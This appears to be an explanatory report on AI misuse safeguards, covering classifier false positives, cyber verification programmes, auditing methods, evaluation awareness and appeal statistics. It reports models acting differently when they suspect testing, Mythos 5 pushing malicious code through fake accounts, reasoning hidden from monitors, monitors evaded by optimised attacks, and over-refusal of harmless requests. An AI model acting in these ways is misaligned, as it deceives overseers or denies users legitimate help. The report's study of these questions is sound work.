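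Other companies' users have similar complaints. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that Google's Gemini app began blocking ordinary fiction after an August update and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Complaints can show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often, because people whose requests go through rarely post about it.

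### When the model itself refuses

Even without a classifier, a trained model can refuse harmless requests by mistake. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Some models at the time refused many of these questions because they reacted to single words like "kill".

Newer models refuse far fewer questions about ordinary knowledge. In the MMLU test, Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including those on virology and computer security, so the tester attributes Fable 5's refusals to its classifiers. But zero refusals in 120 questions is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 2.5%, 50 times the 0.05% in the invented example, so the test can't show that a model's own refusals are rarer than those of a well-tuned classifier.

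Models still wrongly refuse some security questions. Antipov mentions research in which models refused legitimate defensive requests markedly more often when the requests contained sensitive terms. Wording also mattered in OpenAI's comparison of two requests about igniting fireworks, where o3 answered one and refused the other.

Mistakes of both kinds can take time to correct, even though a classifier sits outside the model. Anthropic spent several weeks on the August biology update, rewriting the classifier's rules, preparing new training data and retraining the classifier.

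### Checking who is asking

Because false positives cluster in a few professions, a developer can verify people in those professions and relax the safeguards for them. Suppose a trusted-access programme in the invented example covers 80% of the security engineers' traffic and ends false positives there. The total number of false positives falls from 500 to 100 without any change to the classifier. The share of correct blocks rises from 3.7% to 16%, provided no attacker gets verified. But engineers outside the programme still have 5% of their requests blocked.

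Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Members can use Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet models, with cyber safeguards that depend on the tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
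| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital driving licences or student cards. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and the selfie. Organisations have to supply their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices, which for Red Team Access include background checks.

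Anthropic also keeps members' data by default so that it can watch for misuse. For some users, this is a bigger drawback than the identity check. Fable models already have a default 30-day retention rule, and ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of it. The engineer's techtipsy post objects that applicants give up any exemption from data retention. Under the current terms, organisations that have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, but a small company without one has less choice.

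The engineer would probably qualify for Defense Access. The two-day target is reasonable for someone planning ahead, but too slow for a team that has just discovered a break-in. Security teams should apply for access before they need it.

The programme leaves out several groups, including anyone on the free plan. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, however experienced. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Companies can't yet use the programme in products that let customers prompt the model directly. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, which left out defenders elsewhere whatever their credentials. Biologists need a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, because cyber verification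 doesn't change the biology safeguards.

Approved users may still run into mistaken refusals, according to the current terms of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), also limits access to the uses the applicant described and reserves Anthropic's right to narrow or revoke it.

Anthropic lets business customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 without personal verification through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks their repair. These customers get the defensive work without open-ended access to the model. This suits a programmer who needs to fix a flaw much better than it suits a penetration tester, who needs to carry out attacks.

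OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, also relaxes restrictions for verified users. OpenAI also has a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in the benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Both companies' programmes favour people who can document what they do, which is hard to avoid because an honest beginner is hard to tell from an attacker posing as one.

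### Would attackers simply use an open model?

Critics argue that these safeguards burden only honest users. Cisco Talos points out that attackers can choose open-weight models with fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, or remove the safety training from another model. The techtipsy post makes the same point about criminals, who don't have to apply to anyone.

The argument is right about tasks that open models already do well. Blocking those tasks in Fable barely slows attackers but still wastes defenders' time. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its rule about finding flaws, which is meant to block only what other widely available models can't do. When Anthropic reviewed the flaws that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify in June, it found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify them too.

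The argument is much weaker where the restricted model is better than the alternatives. According to Pogorelec, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Such bugs are especially valuable to an attacker because defenders who rely on other models won't have found and fixed them. In biology, Anthropic's assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get anywhere else. A classifier can't stop a determined attacker from switching to an open model, but it can leave them with a less capable one.

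The protection gained by blocking a task depends on the gap between open and closed models, which changes with every release. A block that made sense in June may achieve almost nothing by December. Developers should therefore keep comparing the tasks they block with what the best open models can do, and stop blocking those for which help has become widely available.

Defenders can switch to open models as well, but not all can do it quickly. Hugging Face managed it during an incident because running such models is its business. Talos doubts that most organisations could do the same. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and to set up a system that automatically sends refused requests to a model they control.

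## Which safeguards can outsiders check?

Most of the figures on how often Claude's safeguards interrupt people come from Anthropic, which also chose what to count. A regulator who took up the case of the programmer with the security flaw might want to check four different things:

- the rule: does the company mean to block such questions?
- its application: why did the system block this one?
- its error rate: how many harmless questions does it block, and how many dangerous ones does it miss?
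- who decided: did the company choose the rule, or did a government ask for it?

Published information can answer one question about a safeguard and leave others open. For example, Anthropic's public list of cyber categories explains the rule fairly well, but it doesn't show how often the classifier puts a request in the wrong category.

| | Trained disposition | Runtime classifier | After-the-fact measure |
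|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Often public, but only as an intention | Categories sometimes public, thresholds usually private | Laws and usage policies public, internal thresholds often private |
| One decision | The answer is visible, its cause uncertain | Repeatable, if the host kept the right records | In the case file, which outsiders rarely see |
| Error rate | Anyone can test, but the model may act differently in a test | The host can sample its logs; outsiders need access | Public counts, with little to show which decisions were wrong |
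| Who decided | Hard to trace through training | In the host's change records | Sometimes revealed in court |

### A specification states an intention

Some developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution is separate from the lists behind Anthropic's classifiers. Outsiders can hold the companies to what these documents say. But the documents only guide training, so a model may still depart from them in situations that the training examples didn't cover, and nobody can find those departures by reading the documents.

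Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares this passage with Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its behavioural audit with tools that read the model's internal activations. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. So the rule is public and clear, but the model often doesn't follow it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

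Individual decisions are hard to check too. If Claude declines to help the programmer, an outsider can see the refusal but has to guess at the cause. A model's written reasoning used to be fairly good evidence of the cause, but it is getting weaker because models are increasingly able to leave out reasons that affected the answer. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring?"), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

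### When the model suspects a test

Anyone with an account can estimate how often a model wrongly refuses or wrongly helps by sending it thousands of requests. The estimate applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

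A model doesn't necessarily act differently when it considers that it might be in a test. The evidence is mixed, and some of it counts against the common worry that models behave well only when tested.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits the usual fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. It gave models a programming task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it seemed likely to have a large effect.

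OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

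The two findings are compatible, because peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The model's guess about the test's purpose seems to be what matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to report the different ways models interpret a test, because a single total mixes interpretations with different effects.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried various prompt framings on smaller open-weight models. On average, 35 models complied with 18% of a set of harmful requests. When the models were told that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are "optimistic upper bounds" on how safely a model behaves in use. The drop with a grader fits this conclusion, but compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the models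 were told that the situation was real. At least in these models, a test prompt without either statement would have made the average model look less safe than it was when told the situation was real.

An auditor therefore can't subtract a fixed amount from a test score to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Even organisations with unusual access disagree about how to interpret test results. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed the test.

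In AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) sensibly recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the setting is simulated. Good behaviour should count for less as evidence when the model suspects a simulation.

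Outsiders could learn more by comparing tests with real use, but that requires real traffic, which most outside auditors don't have. Hsu and Arnesen were able to make the comparison because OpenAI has that traffic.

### What a classifier's records could show

A classifier that only produces a score is easier to check. With the same version and settings, a text should get nearly the same score in a test as in real use. To re-examine the programmer's block, an auditor would need the exchange, the classifier's version, the score, the threshold at the time and what the system did next. If the classifier is a probe, the auditor would also need the version of the main model, because the probe reads that model's activations.

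With those records, the auditor could rerun the decision, then change "exploit" to "repair" in the programmer's request and see whether it is still blocked. The auditor could also count how many of last month's blocks a slightly higher threshold would have prevented. Rerunning the decision would confirm that the request scored above the threshold, but it would not show why the network gave it that score.

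The records would also help auditors estimate error rates, though much more for false positives than for misses. In the invented example from the discussion of false positives, the classifier blocked about 519 of a million requests, 19 of them correctly. A few experts could read all 519. The one harmful request it missed is among the other 999,481, and a random sample of 6,000 of those would have about a 0.6% chance of including it. To find misses, an auditor needs red-teaming or a search aimed at suspicious accounts.

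Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because the logs contain private conversations and companies keep most thresholds and training data to themselves. They may not even know that a safeguard exists. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a plan in the models' system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic would alter requests and steer the model, without telling the user, so that it didn't help develop rival frontier models. After protests, the company replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model. People could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan, since testers could not have detected it by counting refusals.

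### Public records of bans and removals

Action after the fact leaves more public records, largely because of laws about online platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict something a user posted. They must also send those reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry includes the type of content, the law or rule the platform relied on and whether the decision was automated. Researchers can use the database to count decisions by platform and reason.

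Outsiders can't tell from a database entry whether the decision was right, because the platform writes the entry and leaves out the removed material. The database covers material that users post, so it normally has no record of a chatbot refusing to write something.

Lumen, an archive that began at Harvard University, collects takedown requests that companies such as Google choose to share. The requests usually identify the material, so researchers can look for false or abusive complaints. This openness has a limit for intimate images, because a public list of their locations would lead more people to them.

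AI companies also publish some numbers about bans. Anthropic, for example, reports how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals succeeded. Outsiders can't tell from the number of bans whether they were justified. The number of successful appeals is a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, because many people never appeal. Neither number includes the dangerous users the company missed.

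Courts can uncover more about a single case. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, made public an allegation that one OpenAI team overruled another. Outsiders would not ordinarily learn who made such a decision. But a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been harmed, and it exposes one decision out of many thousands.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor sends a safeguard *n* dangerous requests and it stops every one. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

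(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the auditor needs 3/0.0005 = 6,000 clean trials. If one failure appears, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs roughly 9,500 trials to support the same claim.

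The trials also have to be independent. An auditor might write 60 requests and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the rewording hardly affects the result, those 6,000 trials provide little more information than 60 would, and the bound is closer to 5% than to 0.05%.

A more serious problem is that the calculated failure rate applies only to requests drawn the way the auditor drew them, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on one in a million possible prompts. An auditor who tries 6,000 at random has a 99.4% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker can change the prompt after each refusal, keep whatever seems to help and eventually find one that works. The attacker can then reuse that prompt, so the average failure rate doesn't predict how often the attacker will succeed.

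*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI researchers tested a retired monitor, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that watched an AI agent for sabotage. The same monitor missed 0.2 to 0.5% of successful harmful actions when the attacks came from standard prompts, and up to 23% when the researchers had optimised the attacks.

A company can still use the 3/*n* rule to support a claim about ordinary users or a fixed list of known attacks. For attackers who search for weaknesses, it is more useful to measure how much skill, time and money they need to break a safeguard. This is why AISI reports hours of expert work and FAR.AI estimates costs.

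### Standards for what companies report

Outsiders can compare companies only if the companies report the same things. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, based on consultation with 23 experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to some of the most detailed reports at the time, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others left out.

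STREAM deals with what a model can do. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), deals with what stops people from misusing it. Under its seven recommendations, companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each type of biological risk, along with false positives on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards. Capability after a bypass matters because some jailbreaks make a model less accurate.

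GovAI also wants separate results for each major way of offering a model. One score couldn't describe both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example. It recommends updating the assessment when new findings emerge and giving vetted scientists wider access under extra oversight.

These reports would contain a lot of information about rules and error rates, and they would make it harder for a company to advertise robustness without admitting the burden on legitimate users. GovAI acknowledges that today's tests mostly cover model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, for which it offers only a preliminary framework. Companies would still write the reports themselves, so somebody would have to check them.

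### Auditors with inside access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent auditors who see confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users, and that few assess safeguards at all. Their proposal has four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest for frontier AI in general and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies:

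| | Limited assurance (AAL-1) | Moderate assurance (AAL-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a few weeks | At least months |
| Access | Several model versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff interviews |
| Can detect | Basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice |
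| Likely to miss | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; many cases of deliberate deception |

An auditor who can switch classifiers on and off can separate their effect from that of the model's training, which nobody can do reliably through a public API. At moderate assurance, auditors also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Records of decisions let them find out who chose a rule and why.

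The two highest levels are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, but Brundage and colleagues say neither is feasible yet. Even the lower levels depend on the auditor's independence. Companies currently take part voluntarily, and evaluators rely on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Audits also go out of date quickly, since a host can change a classifier's threshold the day after the auditors leave. The proposal therefore includes continuous monitoring and conclusions that expire when the system changes.

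A safety case can give auditors something specific to test. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use the term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer might claim that anonymous users can't get working attack programs from its model. To support this, it would have to show that the classifier covers all traffic, that it stops known attacks, that the tested version is the one in use and that staff fix new bypasses quickly. If an auditor finds one product without the classifier, the main claim fails, even if the classifier did well in tests.

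monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply a similar method to the monitors that watch a developer's own agents. Independent evaluators would work inside the company and test six claims, including that monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent acting without permission. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Writing an argument down makes it easier to correct. Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Three days later, the company clarified that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it. A vaguer report might have hidden this important difference. But the developer writes the safety case and chooses its claims, so a tidy argument can still omit the main danger.

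### Measuring refusals from outside

Some researchers test models without waiting for special access. SpeechMap, a project that tracks what AI models will and won't help people write, runs thousands of prompts on each major model and publishes the results, code and data. When Fable 5 returned with new classifiers in July 2026, SpeechMap found changes on only a small fraction of its prompts. This kind of test can show where a system refuses and when that changes, but not who decided, because, as SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* points out, a company's own choice and a government's private demand can produce identical refusals.

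Counting refusals can also miss subtler restrictions. In a chapter of *"That Violates My Policies"*, a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University describe a way to look for them. Their software turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to argue each side. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged which side each response took.

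When Greene and Shapiro asked for social media posts answering "no" to questions on 19 issues, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both wrote posts answering "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes", OpenAI's model answered "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek's 13%. No model refused a request, so a test that counted only refusals would have found no restriction.

Greene and Shapiro attribute differences between topics to the companies' design choices. That is plausible, but both models had more trouble with "no" than with "yes", so some of the reversals may be ordinary mistakes by the models or the judge. The method is still valuable because it compares what the user requested with what they got. A similar comparison could help uncover tar pitting, in which a system secretly gives a suspected user worse answers.

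### Does disclosure help attackers?

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret. An attacker with a copy of a classifier could test millions of prompts against it privately, without the host logging the failed attempts or banning the attacker's account. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and they expect more secrecy as misuse grows.

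SpeechMap replies that there is "no legitimate secrecy interest" in refusal criteria, because anyone can probe a model to find out what it refuses. This argument is persuasive for broad rules and overall refusal rates, but too sweeping for exact thresholds or unpatched jailbreaks. Finding those by probing takes time and can get an attacker banned, and publishing them would remove both obstacles.

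Much of the information outsiders need isn't dangerous in that way. A false positive rate for each profession, the date of a rule change or the name of the body that requested it would help an attacker very little. Anthropic has published the design of a classifier system, including the formula that combines its two scores, without releasing the detectors. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI also doubts that dangerous information fully explains why companies reveal so little about their biological tests. Companies should publish such low-risk details by default, and show the thresholds, logs and unpatched jailbreaks to auditors bound to keep them confidential.

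## Can a user find out about a block and appeal it?

An audit may eventually establish how often a safeguard errs, but it does little for the programmer whose request a classifier blocked this morning. To contest that one decision, the programmer needs five things:

- notice that a safeguard has acted
- reasons specific enough to answer
- a reviewer with the evidence and the authority to reverse the decision
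- a time limit for the review
- a remedy, such as the missing answer or a restored account

American courts have required official censors to provide some of the same protections. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which to offer, and which are possible depends on whether the safeguard sits in the model, in a runtime classifier or in action after the fact.

| | Trained refusal | Runtime classifier | Ban or takedown |
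|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually visible in the answer | Only if the host sends it | Usual, because the account or post is gone |
| Reasons | The model offers some, which may not be the real cause | A category at most | The rule broken, sometimes with details |
| Reviewer | None, though the model may change its answer | Staff may read feedback later | Staff, and for EU platforms an outside body |
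| Time limit | None needed: the model replies at once | Usually none | Set by law for some platforms, rarely by AI companies |
| Remedy | The answer, if the model gives way | A weaker model's answer, or a better classifier later | The account or post restored |

### Arguing with the model

When a model declines to help, a programmer can explain that the code is their own and may get an answer within seconds, faster than any appeals office would respond. But there is no recorded decision to appeal and nobody to appeal to, and the reasons the model gives may be wrong.

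In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and gave a fuller reason only after further prompting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the material. El Touny could see the refusal but couldn't tell who had blocked the content or under what rule. If a separate filter blocked it, Copilot's explanation may have been a guess.

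A model that takes users' explanations into account can be misled by false ones. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 got it to help them by claiming to be testing their clients' defences, which is what an honest tester would say. Safe completion reduces this problem by giving less weight to users' stated motives, but this also makes honest explanations less effective.

### What a classifier tells the user

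According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Claude apps notify users when a request has gone to a weaker model and name that model. API calls return a refusal with a coded category. A programmer would therefore know, for example, that the cyber classifier had blocked the request, but not which words triggered it or how close the score was to the threshold.

The programmer can add "this is my own code" to the request, which changes the text the classifier reads, but the classifier can't check the claim. Users can report a mistake with a feedback button or, for API requests, an appeal form. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Anthropic says these reports help it tune the classifiers. That may prevent later false positives, but the statement doesn't promise the programmer a reply.

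### Fable 5's hidden restriction

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards did not notify users when it acted. Anthropic disclosed this in a short passage of a 319-page system card, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips.

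Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by rewriting the user's prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of the model's weights. The user would see an ordinary answer from Fable 5.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share.

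According to its original wording, the restriction targeted model development, although reports differ on what it did and whom it was aimed at. It did not target distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The card listed distillation attempts among the cases with visible safeguards. Anthropic also wrote in its launch announcement that it would send flagged distillation requests to Opus 4.8 and tell users. The announcement didn't mention the hidden restriction.

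The two are easy to confuse because both hinder rival developers, and Anthropic defended the hidden one partly by pointing out that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, but according to the original card, requests would not be rerouted and Fable 5 itself would give the weakened answer.

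Anthropic said its motive was safety: in the revised card, it says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious the risk is. Critics doubted this motive or thought it irrelevant. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's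 disease.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden one could be much narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that making the safeguard visible would increase false positives.

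That reasoning is sound, but it covers only the requests the safeguard affects. Zvi points out that many more people would suspect it had affected theirs, and would blame sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. A false positive also does more damage when it is hidden, as with tar pitting, because a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may abandon a good idea when the experiment fails.

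The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Howard's complaint about who gets to use the best model for research still applies.

### How often AI companies reverse a ban

An account ban is much better suited to appeal than a blocked request because it is a single decision about one person, with a date and usually a file of evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Its reports for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025 contain comparable totals.

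| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

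The last two columns are approximate because Anthropic may receive an appeal in one period and decide it in a later one. In the latest half-year, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. We can't tell which from the totals, because they combine bans made for different reasons, such as requesting help with weapons and signing up in an unsupported country.

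The appeal procedure is minimal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a banned user logs in, fills out a form and gets a reply "as soon as we can". People on consumer plans who are banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they can keep their old conversations even if the ban was a mistake.

OpenAI promises less about notice. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that OpenAI "may" notify users with reasons and "may" reassess a decision after an appeal. The company commits to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds, but sets no deadline. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes complaint figures for its European services in spreadsheets with its yearly EU report, so there is no worldwide number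 to compare with Anthropic's.

*Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows how an appeal can fail even when the company has made a mistake. The user rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply, apparently from support staff, confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told affected users to open a support ticket. One thread can't show how common this is, but a user who doesn't know about the bug won't know what to put in the appeal.

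### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms and online marketplaces to give users reasons for a removal or suspension. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone.

Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide. The remedy is weak because their decisions don't bind the platform. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* notes that the platform only has to engage with them in good faith.

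People who use these routes often win. The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026); Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which analyzes the platforms' own reports; and the *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies.

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Number | Went against the platform |
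|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms (European Commission) | The act's first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| The largest platforms (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Outside bodies (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Outside bodies (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

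The 85.5% is misleading because many of the user victories it counts are probably cases that nobody examined. The Appeals Centre's figures suggest this explanation rather than the two Maynard considers, which are stronger cases and platforms that judge themselves too kindly. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content, the Centre can decide for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. Counting those decisions as losses for the platforms would raise the rate at which they lose at the Centre from 59% to 88%.

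These percentages don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they can win. The rates also vary widely by company. In Maynard's data, the clothing marketplace SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of the complaints it ruled on, while YouTube did so in 9.6%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

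Account suspensions are the closest parallel to a chatbot ban, and the appeals procedure works worst for them because platforms often don't give the reviewer enough evidence. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got enough evidence to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, and others sent only the user's profile text. Across all types of dispute, decisions took 65 days on average, and the Centre often doesn't learn whether the platform complied.

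Complaining also carries a risk. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for filing "manifestly unfounded complaints", almost all on YouTube. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process.

### Do these rules cover chatbots?

The act's appeal rules cover chatbots only in part, and exactly how far they apply isn't settled. They deal with content that users provide and platforms spread to the public. A post that a platform removes fits this description, but a private request that a model declines does not fit it well. An account suspension fits better, provided the service falls within the act.

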